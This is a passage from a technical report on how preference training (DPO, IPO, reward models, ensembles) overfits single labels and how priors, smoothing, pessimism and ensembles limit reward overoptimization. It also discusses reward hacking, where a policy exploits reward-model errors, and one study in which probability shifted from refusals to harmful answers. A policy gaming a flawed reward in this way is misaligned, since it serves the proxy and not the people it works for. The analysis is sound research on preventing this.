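| 0 | 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 16% | 2.2% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.19% | 75% |
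| 3 | 0.6 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 98.7% |

The preferred response briefly gains probability, then loses almost all of it. "Bring" appears in both responses, so training does not raise its probability, while the probability of "water" keeps rising and pushes that of "Bring" down. The policy ends up repeating the word that best distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

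Fisch and colleagues prove two results of this kind for responses of equal length. An upper bound on the winner's probability falls with every training step, though the probability itself can still rise briefly, as it does in the table. The winner also becomes less likely relative to a response that only repeats the word with the largest Δ, unless the winner already scores as high.

The winner falls behind fastest when the two responses are nearly the same. If a 100-word winner differs from the loser in a single word, its log-probability falls behind the repeated word's by 99 for every unit of τ. If the two responses share no words and neither repeats any, the winner does not fall behind. A developer would therefore have to stop training early to protect the near-identical pairs, which would leave the more distinct pairs underfitted.

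In the table, the probability of "bring water" has fallen to 0.7% when the reward gap reaches 1, so this failure does not depend on an infinite gap or on having only one label. If 1,000 raters had labelled the pair and 731 had preferred "bring water", the best-fitting gap would be 1 and the policy would be the same. A larger β helps here. At a β of 1, the gap reaches 1 when τ is 0.5, and "bring water" still has a probability of 16%.

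A real language model generates each word based on context, so it can learn to write "water" after "bring" without writing it everywhere. The example shows how shared parameters can shift probability to a response that no rater preferred, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Evidence that preferred responses lose probability

The DPO loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. For example, with a β of 0.1, the reward gap widens by 5 if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected response's falls by 70.

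Several groups have seen this in language models. Arka Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO reduced the probability of preferred responses on common datasets, especially when the two responses differed by only a few words. That agrees with the bag-of-words result.

Noam Razin and colleagues (2025) studied where the probability went. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They trace the effect to pairs whose responses have similar hidden representations, and extra labels would not make those responses less similar.

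DPO may add to the problem because it can make large updates on the pairs with the least reliable or least informative labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that DPO's updates are strong when the policy ranks a pair the opposite way from its label, or when it gives both responses low probability. Mislabelled pairs often meet the first condition, and near-identical pairs may meet both. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that DPO can produce degenerate policies when labels are noisy or raters have little confidence in them.

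*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are rare under the reference policy. Raising a response's probability from 10<sup>−12</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> increases its implicit reward by 0.92 at a β of 0.1, but the policy will still almost never write it. Changes like this can account for much of a wide implicit reward gap without visibly affecting what the policy writes.

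A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always harmful. Any particular 100-word summary is extremely unlikely, and the probability may have shifted to a better summary with different wording. A developer has to look at what the policy now writes to find out. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence of harm than a falling log-probability because it measured the responses the policy wrote.

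### How closely real training matches the proofs

In the 2024 abstract of their paper, Fisch and colleagues wrote that DPO assigns rewards that tend towards infinity because each pair has only one annotation, or at most a few. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they left out this explanation and wrote only that DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit in practice and grow towards infinity. The later wording fits the evidence better. Single labels guarantee infinite reward gaps in the simplified case, but the studies of language models did not test whether collecting more labels per pair would stop the preferred responses from losing probability.

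The simplified case rests on three assumptions, and real training meets them to different degrees.

In most preference datasets, few pairs share a response, although datasets built from rankings, like OpenAI's, are an exception. Using several raters often makes no difference, because the dataset doesn't record where they disagreed. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that the vast majority of datasets either used a single rater or released only aggregated preferences.

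No language model has a separate parameter for each response. Fisch and colleagues argue that this assumption is still closer to reality than it looks, because policies can have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. A policy could therefore plausibly fit every label. But the shared parameters also determine which unlabelled responses gain probability, and Corollary 1 does not cover that. The probability might go to good paraphrases of the winner if the network generalizes well, though the "Yes" example shows that it can also go to a response with the opposite meaning.

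Real training runs also stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. In experiments on Reddit summaries, Fisch and colleagues trained policies for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about five passes through a dataset of 30,000 pairs. They used a validation set to choose which version of the policy to keep. A policy selected this way can be far from any global minimum.

DPO can still be useful under these conditions. Fisch and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare responses from a DPO-trained policy with those from the policy before preference training, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. The DPO responses won 64.2% of the comparisons and lost 34.8%.

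## Ways to keep a single model's rewards finite

Training an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute as training one, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than remedies that need less compute. Several of these keep a single model's rewards finite by changing its loss, its labels or how long it trains.

### One pair with one label

Fitting a score table by maximum likelihood to a pair with a single label makes the reward gap g infinite. Three common remedies keep it finite.

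A **Gaussian prior** treats very wide gaps as unlikely before any label arrives. If the gap has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², its most probable value after one win maximises log σ(g) − g²/(2s²). Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\sigma(-g) = \frac{g}{s^2}.$$

The left side falls as g grows and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution, g = 0.40 for a variance of 1 and g = 1.6 for a variance of 10. Developers usually apply such a prior as an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared scores or weights to the loss.

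**Label smoothing** lowers the target probability for the recorded win from 1 to 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, the loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.9, so the reward gap g is log 9, or about 2.2. Some papers define ε differently. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) spreads it over all possible outcomes, including the recorded one, so with two outcomes an ε of 0.1 gives a target of 0.95 and a gap of about 2.9. The same paper shows that smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls the predicted probabilities towards a uniform distribution, which is 50/50 for a preference pair.

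**Early stopping** doesn't change the loss but ends training while the gap is still finite. In the earlier calculation for a single pair, the gap is 2.2 after a training time of 10 and 4.6 after 100, where training time is the step size times the number of steps.

The remedies differ more when several raters label the same pair and all agree:

| Remedy | Gap after 1 label | After 10 unanimous labels | After 100 unanimous labels |
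|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior, variance 1 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian prior, variance 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Early stopping, same number of passes | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

A prior lets the reward gap widen as evidence accumulates, while smoothing produces the same gap for a hundred unanimous votes as for one. Smoothing also distorts preferences that the labels measure well. If 99% of a large group of raters prefer one response, smoothing shrinks the gap from the correct 4.6 to 2.1. Early stopping gives wider gaps to pairs with more labels because each label adds to the pair's updates.

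Each remedy makes an assumption about preferences in general. The prior's variance describes how large the true reward gaps usually are. Smoothing labels by 0.1 amounts to assuming that nine in ten raters would agree with any recorded label. Early stopping makes its assumption implicitly, through the step size and the number of steps.

None of these methods can learn the true preference probability from one label. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the first response in one pair and 95% prefer it in another, and both labels record a win for the first response. The true gaps are 0.2 and 2.9, but both pairs get the same fitted gap because their labels are the same. A developer can only choose a setting that is right on average, and that takes extra data. For the Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 72% of the time, so the calibrated ε for a score table would be about 0.28, which gives a gap of about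 0.94.

The remedies are more useful when a model shares weights between pairs. In the earlier example, raters preferred the detailed summary in seven of ten pairs, but a linear model that trained indefinitely became certain that they would prefer it in any new pair. With smoothing of 0.1, the model's predicted probability of that preference settles at 0.69. With a Gaussian prior on every weight, the probability is 0.64 for a variance of 1 and 0.73 for a variance of 10. All three are close to the raters' 70% because the weights specific to each pair stay small, so the shared weight on detail does not have to grow to offset them.

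### Priors and smoothing in trained models

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that when a reward model was trained on graded labels without regularisation, the scores of preferred responses kept rising and those of rejected responses kept falling, on both training and held-out pairs. With a regularisation strength of 0.1 or 1, the scores stayed bounded. The paper also proves that graded labels alone don't keep the scores bounded. The model's thresholds between grades such as "slightly better" and "better" are adjustable and can grow along with the scores, so the loss can get arbitrarily low.

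*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a coding agent's attempts at the same task and fits small tables of Bradley-Terry scores to the results, with an L2 penalty on the scores. A task with two attempts has one comparison, and a task with eight has 20 of the 28 possible ones. With so few comparisons, one attempt will often win all of its own, and its score would be infinite without the penalty.

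A Bayesian model can apply the prior to the preference probability instead. The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) outputs a preference probability and its confidence in it, and is penalized for moving away from a prior. The paper proves that if the model can choose both outputs freely for a pair, the best values are finite and unique. It calls this a guarantee against over-optimization, by which it means preference probabilities converging to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover the trained policy's true reward, and Rashidinejad and Tian's examples show that this can fall even when reward gaps are tightly limited.

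Most of the evidence for label smoothing comes from other tasks. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning made language models considerably less well calibrated and that smoothing helped preserve calibration. However, smoothing was much less effective in some settings, which the paper links to the models' hidden size and vocabulary size. Those models predict the next word from a large vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to a reward model that chooses between two outcomes. *RRPO* (2025) uses smoothing in a reward model for emotional speech, where the label for a recording is often debatable, but combines it with two other forms of regularisation.

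### A fixed target for each gap

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with one that has a finite target. Let h be DPO's implicit reward gap divided by β, which is the change, relative to the reference policy, in the log odds of the winner over the loser. As Fisch and colleagues write it, the IPO loss for a pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

This loss rises again once h passes 1/τ, so the best fit is finite. A smaller τ moves the policy further. The odds in favour of the winner rise by a factor of 2.7 when τ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when τ is 0.1.

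If many raters label one pair and a share p of them prefer the first response, the best value of h is (2p − 1)/τ. IPO can therefore distinguish a 60% preference from a 90% one, given enough labels. But a single label sets the target to 1/τ, as if every rater agreed, so IPO, like the other remedies, can't tell from one label how strong the preference is.

Fisch and colleagues also object that a new label can make IPO shrink the very reward gap that the label supports. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. IPO sets both gaps to 1/τ, which puts A above C by 2/τ. Now a rater compares A with C directly and prefers A. This agrees with the other two labels, but IPO's target for the new pair is also 1/τ, which is less than the existing gap. Minimizing the loss over all three labels shrinks the gap between A and C to 4/(3τ) and the other two gaps to 2/(3τ).

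Their Proposition 7 extends this to longer chains. If n responses are ranked and only neighbouring pairs have labels, the top score exceeds the bottom one by (n − 1)/τ. If every pair has a label that agrees with the ranking, the difference is 2(n − 1)/(nτ). For a ranking of nine responses, like some of those OpenAI collected, using all 36 pairs instead of the eight neighbouring ones reduces the difference from 8/τ to about 1.8/τ.

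IPO can be partly defended. When every pair has one label, each response's score equals its wins minus its losses, divided by nτ. This score measures how many of the other responses it beats, and there is no reason for that to grow without limit. The objection still applies when some pairs have no label, because adding a comparison with an obvious result changes the scores. It doesn't arise when each response appears in only one pair.

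Fisch and colleagues compare IPO with a pessimistic version of DPO, which adds a penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy writes. For a single pair, they approximate this penalty using only the two labelled responses. The best implicit reward gap is then log(α − 1), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. An α of 10 gives log 9, the same gap as label smoothing with an ε of 0.1. When they solved the three-response problem numerically, adding the third comparison clearly changed IPO's solution but made no visible difference to pessimistic DPO's.

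### Pessimism about rarely compared responses

Label smoothing and IPO set the same target for every label, however little other evidence there is. Pessimistic maximum likelihood instead lowers a response's score by an amount that depends on how often raters have compared it with others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed it in 2023, and in their later paper, Zhu and colleagues give the adjusted score of response a as

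$$\hat r_{\mathrm{PE}}(a) = \hat r_{\mathrm{MLE}}(a) - \frac{\lambda_a}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the total number of labels. The factor λ<sub>a</sub> comes from the comparison graph and is larger for responses with fewer comparisons. A policy trained on these scores is less likely to choose a response whose high score rests on one lucky win.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply a similar penalty to DPO. They assume that the true reward of each response lies within a distance κ(a) of its estimate and look for the policy that does best in the worst case. For any policy, the worst case is that every reward is as low as it can be, so the answer is the usual formula with r − κ in place of r:

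$$\pi_{\mathrm{robust}}(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(a)-\kappa(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

This equals the ordinary DPO policy multiplied by exp(−κ(a)/β) and rescaled, so developers can adjust a trained policy without retraining it.

The distance κ(a) is √ρ, which is the same for every response, times a number that depends on the comparison graph. In the three-armed bandit, with 1,000 comparisons between the first two responses and one between the first and third, that number is 0.33 for each of the first two and 0.67 for the third. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the third response wins its only comparison by luck, so that it and the first both have a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0. If √ρ is 1, subtracting κ(a) lowers the rewards to 0.67 for the first response, −0.33 for the second and 0.33 for the third, so the first is again the best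 choice.

The example works only because the rewards have an upper limit. Without one, a score could be infinite, and subtracting a finite penalty would leave it infinite. When Zhu and colleagues tested pessimistic maximum likelihood on a bandit without such a limit, it showed both overfitting and overoptimization, which they suggest may be due to the unbounded rewards.

A loose limit gives little protection either. In the theorem of Ahmed and colleagues, √ρ is inversely proportional to the logistic function's smallest possible slope when all rewards lie between −B and B. The inverse of this slope contributes a factor of 9.5 when B is 1 and about 22,000 when B is 5, so the penalty may be too large to be useful when the reward range is wide.

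The 2023 guarantee also requires good coverage, meaning that the best response appears in at least a fixed share of comparisons as the dataset grows. If it appears in only a few, the penalty lowers its score too. This worsens what Rashidinejad and Tian call Type II reward hacking, in which a good response looks bad by chance.

The theorem for robust DPO also requires the comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt. When a prompt has only one pair, which is the most common case, both responses have the same number of comparisons and get the same graph-based penalty, so the penalty doesn't change the gap between their rewards.

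Ahmed and colleagues tested robust DPO in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, where some actions had far more comparisons than others. Robust DPO earned an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model test used a different adjustment, based on how far apart the model placed the two responses in a pair. Accuracy on Anthropic's data stayed at 0.58, and the confidence interval, roughly 0.48 to 0.67, includes chance. The log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew from 22.0 to as much as 23.1. They count this in the method's favour, but a wider gap does not show that a policy has become less overconfident.

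### Iterative data smoothing

Confidence intervals for a large neural network are costly to calculate, and its rewards may have no natural limit. Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing (IDS) to penalise rarely compared responses without needing either. It gives every label a soft version y, which starts at 1 for a recorded win, and then alternates two updates:

1. Update the model by gradient descent with step size α, using the current soft labels as targets.
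2. Move each soft label part of the way towards the model's new prediction, y ← (1 − η)y + ησ(g), where η is the label step and g is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner.

In the neural-network experiments, η was 0.7. If the model gives a recorded winner a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the soft label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. In the next epoch, the model trains towards 0.72 instead of 1.

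The method relies on these updates having different speeds. The gap for a pair with k labels changes at a rate proportional to αk, while the soft labels change at rate η. Zhu and colleagues choose the two steps so that η falls between these two cases:

- If a pair has many labels, its gap changes much faster than its soft labels. The model's probability approaches the share of raters who chose the first response while the soft labels are still close to the original ones.
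- If a pair has few labels, its soft labels change much faster than its gap. They reach the model's prediction while it is still near one half, and the gap stays small.

Their proof describes these dynamics with two differential equations. For a pair with many labels, the model's probability is close to the vote share if training stops after the gap settles but before the soft labels change much. The only stationary point they find, where both updates stop, has a gap of zero and a soft label of one half. Under these equations, training indefinitely would therefore make IDS lose the well-measured preferences too, so its accuracy depends on when training stops.

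That result holds for the equations in the proof, but the algorithm can stop at other points. Suppose two of three raters prefer the first response, and the model and all three soft labels give it a probability of 0.6. The soft labels already match the model's prediction, so updating the model or the labels changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover this case because its equations move the soft label of every recorded winner towards the same probability, even when raters chose different winners.

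For a pair with one label, even the equations in the proof allow a finite gap. The difference between the soft label and the prediction drives both updates, so the gap grows by α/η for each unit that the soft label falls. Both stop when the soft label equals the prediction, which gives

$$g = \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\,\sigma(-g).$$

This is the equation for a Gaussian prior with variance α/η, so IDS handles an isolated label much as an L2 penalty would. The gap depends on the step sizes. It is 0.40 if the two steps are equal, and 1.6 if the model's step is ten times the label step.

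Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the original labels but gives less weight to pairs on which the model is uncertain. With unlimited data, the true rewards are a stationary point of this version. In preliminary experiments, however, it overfitted and did worse than the original version. They think this suggests that guarantees for unlimited data may not predict how a method performs with few samples per parameter.

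In the bandit simulation, the test loss of IDS fell until it converged, while the losses of ordinary and pessimistic maximum likelihood eventually rose. With a weak KL penalty, the policy based on IDS reached the best possible reward, while the other two overoptimized. Zhu and colleagues ran only one random seed, to keep the plot readable, and they note that the results depend heavily on which labels the simulation draws.

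In the experiments with neural reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, the test loss kept falling under IDS after it had begun to rise under maximum likelihood. The larger models gained more after the first epoch, perhaps because their predictions made better soft labels. The policy's true reward also kept growing under IDS, instead of falling as it did under maximum likelihood.

Some of this stability, including the steady decline in the loss, may come from choosing checkpoints rather than from the soft labels. At the end of each epoch, Zhu and colleagues restored the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, because a bad set of soft labels could harm the next epoch. They measured the reported loss on separate test data, so the improvement is not an artefact of testing on the validation set. The preference labels were simulated, so the experiments don't show how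 IDS handles real raters' consistent biases, which the model would learn and then copy into its soft labels.

### Limiting the reward after the fit

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit the rewards that the policy receives. Preference as Reward (PAR), which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, introduced, replaces the score r(x, y) with

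$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where y<sub>ref</sub> is a response from the reference policy. By default they average this over ten reference responses, although one works nearly as well. The result is the model's own probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

PAR mainly reduces the differences between high scores. Suppose one response scores 5 above the reference and another scores 10 above it. With the KL penalty of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the best policy for the original scores would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by e<sup>1000</sup>. PAR gives them rewards of 0.99995 and 0.993, which reduces the factor to about 4. But the odds of a response that scores 5 above the reference over one that scores the same as the reference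 are still multiplied by about e<sup>99</sup>. PAR with a single reference response also keeps the reward model's ranking, so a bad response that ranks first because of a lucky win still ranks first.

They compared PAR with other methods by training Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses. The table shows each policy's results after one epoch. The win rates compare each policy with the one before PPO, corrected for response length. MT-Bench is a separate test of chat quality.

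| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original rewards | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| L2 penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| Rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
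| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The L2 penalty keeps the best-fitting rewards finite, but the policy trained on them still collapsed. Fu and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, 0.005, so a stronger penalty might have worked. Clipping also failed even though it limits the reward at every step, perhaps because the limits move up with the policy's average score. Two ways of rescaling a single model's rewards beat the average of five models.

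The scores are low partly because every policy was tested after a full epoch. The policy trained on the original rewards improved at first and then deteriorated, so an earlier version would have done much better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, which makes the stopping time less critical. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, lowering the learned reward and improving the win rate.

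"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" attributes PAR's benefit mostly to its effect on the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to excessive policy updates. In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR prevented collapse in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not collapse with or without PAR. PAR helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm without a separate critic, which fits this explanation.

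Centring the rewards has a weaker justification. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty on the squared sum of the winner's and loser's scores in a reward model for text and images. Like the batch penalty of Hong and colleagues, this penalty doesn't limit the gap between the two scores, because opposite scores cancel out. *BaseReward* tried strengths from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its standard training.

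## What disagreement within an ensemble can and cannot reveal

Remedies for a single reward model limit its scores without identifying which are wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble can help identify them. If five models trained for the same task give a response very different scores, most of them must be wrong about it, and a developer can lower the response's reward. But an error that all five share causes no disagreement, so the usefulness of disagreement depends on what differs between the models.

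### How the members differ

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to fine-tune each one with a different random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) start every member from the same pretrained language model and train it on the same data. The seed changes only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs.

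Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed determines a model's initial weights and the sample of text it is trained on, so models with different seeds represent text differently before they are trained on any preference labels.

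Members can also train on different labels. One way is to give each member a bootstrap sample, which is n labels drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of n, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained this way. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses a simpler scheme that gives each label a weight of 0 or 2 in each member, with equal probability. Members can also come from different model families. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses five models from three families.

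### Rules for combining scores

Suppose four members give a response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The usual rules combine these scores very differently:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Median | 2 |
| Mean | 1.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.68 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.2 |
| Minimum | −1 |

Coste and colleagues point out that one member's overestimate can raise the mean enough for the policy to exploit it. Using the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward, but it can be too cautious. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is a compromise. The right multiple depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance.

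Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. For K members with scores r<sub>i</sub>, the combined reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

This is the lowest average reward an adversary could produce by reweighting the members, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from equal weights. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

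That approximation can be very inaccurate in a small ensemble. For the five scores above, with a β of 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the variance approximation gives −5.8, far below the lowest score any member assigned.

### Putting the members on a common scale

Preference labels do not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so each ensemble member can learn a different one. This constant does not affect how a single model ranks responses to the same prompt, but in an ensemble it can change which response ranks highest.

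Suppose one member scores two summaries at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Adding 10 to both of the first member's scores doesn't change how well it fits the labels. But the lower score for each summary then comes from the other member, so an ensemble that takes the minimum ranks the second summary higher. If 10 is added to the other member's scores instead, the ensemble ranks the first summary higher. Taking the mean ranks the first summary higher in every case, because each added constant raises both averages equally.

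Eisenstein and colleagues therefore consider the median and minimum meaningless until something fixes the constants. They add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}(r) = L(r) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)+r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)^2,$$

with η set to 0.01 for their preference data. When each response appears in only one pair, this fixes the constant without limiting the gap, like the similar penalty in *BaseReward*. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need the penalty.

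Members may also differ in how wide their gaps are. If one member trained for longer and its gaps are three times as wide as the others', it has three times as much influence on the mean as each of them. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by subtracting a constant from each member's scores and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated on separate calibration data. They note that this does not automatically remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, so an ensemble may also need a per-prompt adjustment.

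### Three sources of error

Let r̂(D, s) be the score that a model gives a response after training on labels D with random seed s, and let r* be the true reward. Write r̄(D) for the average score over all seeds, and r̄ for the average over all seeds and all the datasets that the same collection process could have produced. The error then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\hat r(D,s)-r^* = \underbrace{\hat r(D,s)-\bar r(D)}_{\text{chance in training}} + \underbrace{\bar r(D)-\bar r}_{\text{chance in the labels}} + \underbrace{\bar r-r^*}_{\text{common error}}.$$

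*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) makes a similar division for supervised learning. Chance in the labels covers which pairs developers happened to collect and how raters judged them. Common error is the average error that would remain if developers repeated the whole process many times, such as error from most raters' preference for long summaries.

Raters can disagree without making an error. If hundreds of labels for a pair split evenly, every ensemble member should give that pair a preference probability near one half.

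| What differs between members | Chance in training | Chance in the labels | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Detects the fine-tuning part | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pretraining seed | Detects the pretraining and fine-tuning parts | Misses it | Misses it |
| Bootstrap sample and fine-tuning seed | Detects the fine-tuning part | Detects it approximately | Misses it |
| Model family | Detects the pretraining and fine-tuning parts | Misses it | Detects only errors specific to one family |

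If all members train on the same labels, an unlucky label affects all of them. Adding members averages out the randomness in training but does not reduce the label error. Members with different pretraining may generalise differently from an unlucky label, and their disagreement on new responses can then reveal some of the resulting error, but they all still fit the label itself.

In the classification experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), randomness in training accounted for more of the disagreement among ensemble members than resampling the data did. This helps explain why ensembles that differ only by seed often work well, but it may not apply to reward models, which usually start from one pretrained model and have a single label for most pairs. *Position* (2025) recommends treating any such uncertainty estimate as a lower bound on how uncertain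 the model should be.

Afrin and Shihab show how misleading low disagreement can be. Suppose every member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part specific to that member. Both ensembles below have five members, and each member's error has a total variance of 1:

| Variance of the shared part | Variance of the member-specific part | Expected variance between members | Error variance of the mean score |
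|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The ensemble with mostly shared errors has one ninth of the disagreement, but the error variance of its mean is over three times as high. Averaging its five members reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent ones would. Selecting high-scoring responses then makes the remaining error matter more. If the errors are normally distributed and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, then by the bound that Afrin and Shihab prove, the average overestimate is at most 2.9 for the ensemble with mostly shared errors and 1.6 for the other.

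A developer cannot tell from the members' scores alone how much error they all share. If all five members score a long summary 2 points higher than a short one, the long summary may be better, or all five may overrate length. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements.

The outside evidence has its own errors. If a developer measures every member against one imperfect judge, the judge's noise looks the same as an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two judges with independent errors. The judges' noise then drops out of the covariance between the errors measured against one judge and those measured against the other.

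### One misleading label

The three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues illustrates these differences. Response A has a true reward of 1, and responses B and C each have a true reward of 0. Raters have compared A with B 1,000 times and A with C only once, and C won that comparison by luck. The ensemble calculation that follows is original to this report.

If the members differ only by seed, they all train on C's win, and the best fit puts C infinitely far above A in every member, so no combination rule helps. Longer training also removes the disagreement that might have helped the developer notice the problem. By the earlier formula for a single pair, two members whose gaps start at −1 and 1 have gaps of 4.55 and 4.60 after a training time of 100, which leaves almost no spread to penalise.

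Bootstrap samples do better because some members are trained without the label. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) notes that a bootstrap sample contains 63.2% of the data points on average, so each member's sample omits C's win with probability of about 0.37. The chance that at least one member's sample omits it is 1 − 0.632<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%, with five members and 75% with three. With the weights of 0 or 2 that Gleave and Irving use, the chance for five members is 97%.

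To compare the members, fix B's score at 0 in each of them, which puts A's score close to 1. Members that see C's win give C an infinite score. Suppose the others leave C at a starting score of 0. Whether the ensemble ranks A above C then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Members that must omit C's win | Chance of this with five members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All five | 0.7% |
| Median | At least three | 26% |
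| Mean minus the standard deviation | At least three | 26% |
| Mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance | At least one | 90% |
| Minimum | At least one | 90% |

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score acts as a majority vote. If k of the five members give C a very large score M and the rest give it 0, the mean is kM/5 and the standard deviation is M√(k(5 − k))/5, so the difference is positive only if k is at least 3. The variance grows with M² and the mean only with M, so if the members disagree, subtracting any fixed multiple of the variance instead gives a negative score once M is large enough.

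The minimum succeeds here only because B's score sets a common level. A table trained by gradient descent from zero would lack this level, because each update raises the winner's score as much as it lowers the loser's, which keeps the average at zero. If a member trained on C's win puts C 10 points above A, it scores A, B and C at −3, −4 and 7. A member trained without that label scores them at 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The minimum is −3 for A and 0 for C, so the ensemble chooses C.

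The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues prevents this. With η at 0.01, the 1,000 comparisons with B keep A's score near 0.5. A's score can't fall far enough to balance C's, so C's score stops at about 3.1 in members trained on its win. The minimum across members then ranks A first whenever at least one member's training data omits that label. The mean still ranks C first if at least one member's data includes it.

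### What the bootstrap and the minimum cost

Now suppose C is worth 2 and its win was labeled correctly. The labels are the same, so the minimum still ranks C below A 90% of the time, although C is now the best response. The ensemble's disagreement shows that C's score depends on one label, but not whether that label is right.

A response worth 2 beats A with probability 0.73, and a worthless one does so with probability 0.27. If good and worthless responses were equally common among those compared once, 73% of the winners would be good, and rejecting them would usually be a mistake. Choosing wrongly between A and C loses 1 unit of value either way, so rejecting C is better on average only if worthless responses outnumber good ones by more than 2.7 to 1 among all responses compared once.

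Bootstrap samples also protect only against errors that rest on very few labels. If m labels share the same misleading pattern, a member omits all of them with a probability of about e<sup>−m</sup>. The chance that at least one of five members omits them all is 52% for two such labels, 23% for three and 3% for five labels. When one rater ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so resampling individual pairs will almost never remove a given response. To remove it more often, a developer would have to resample whole rankings.

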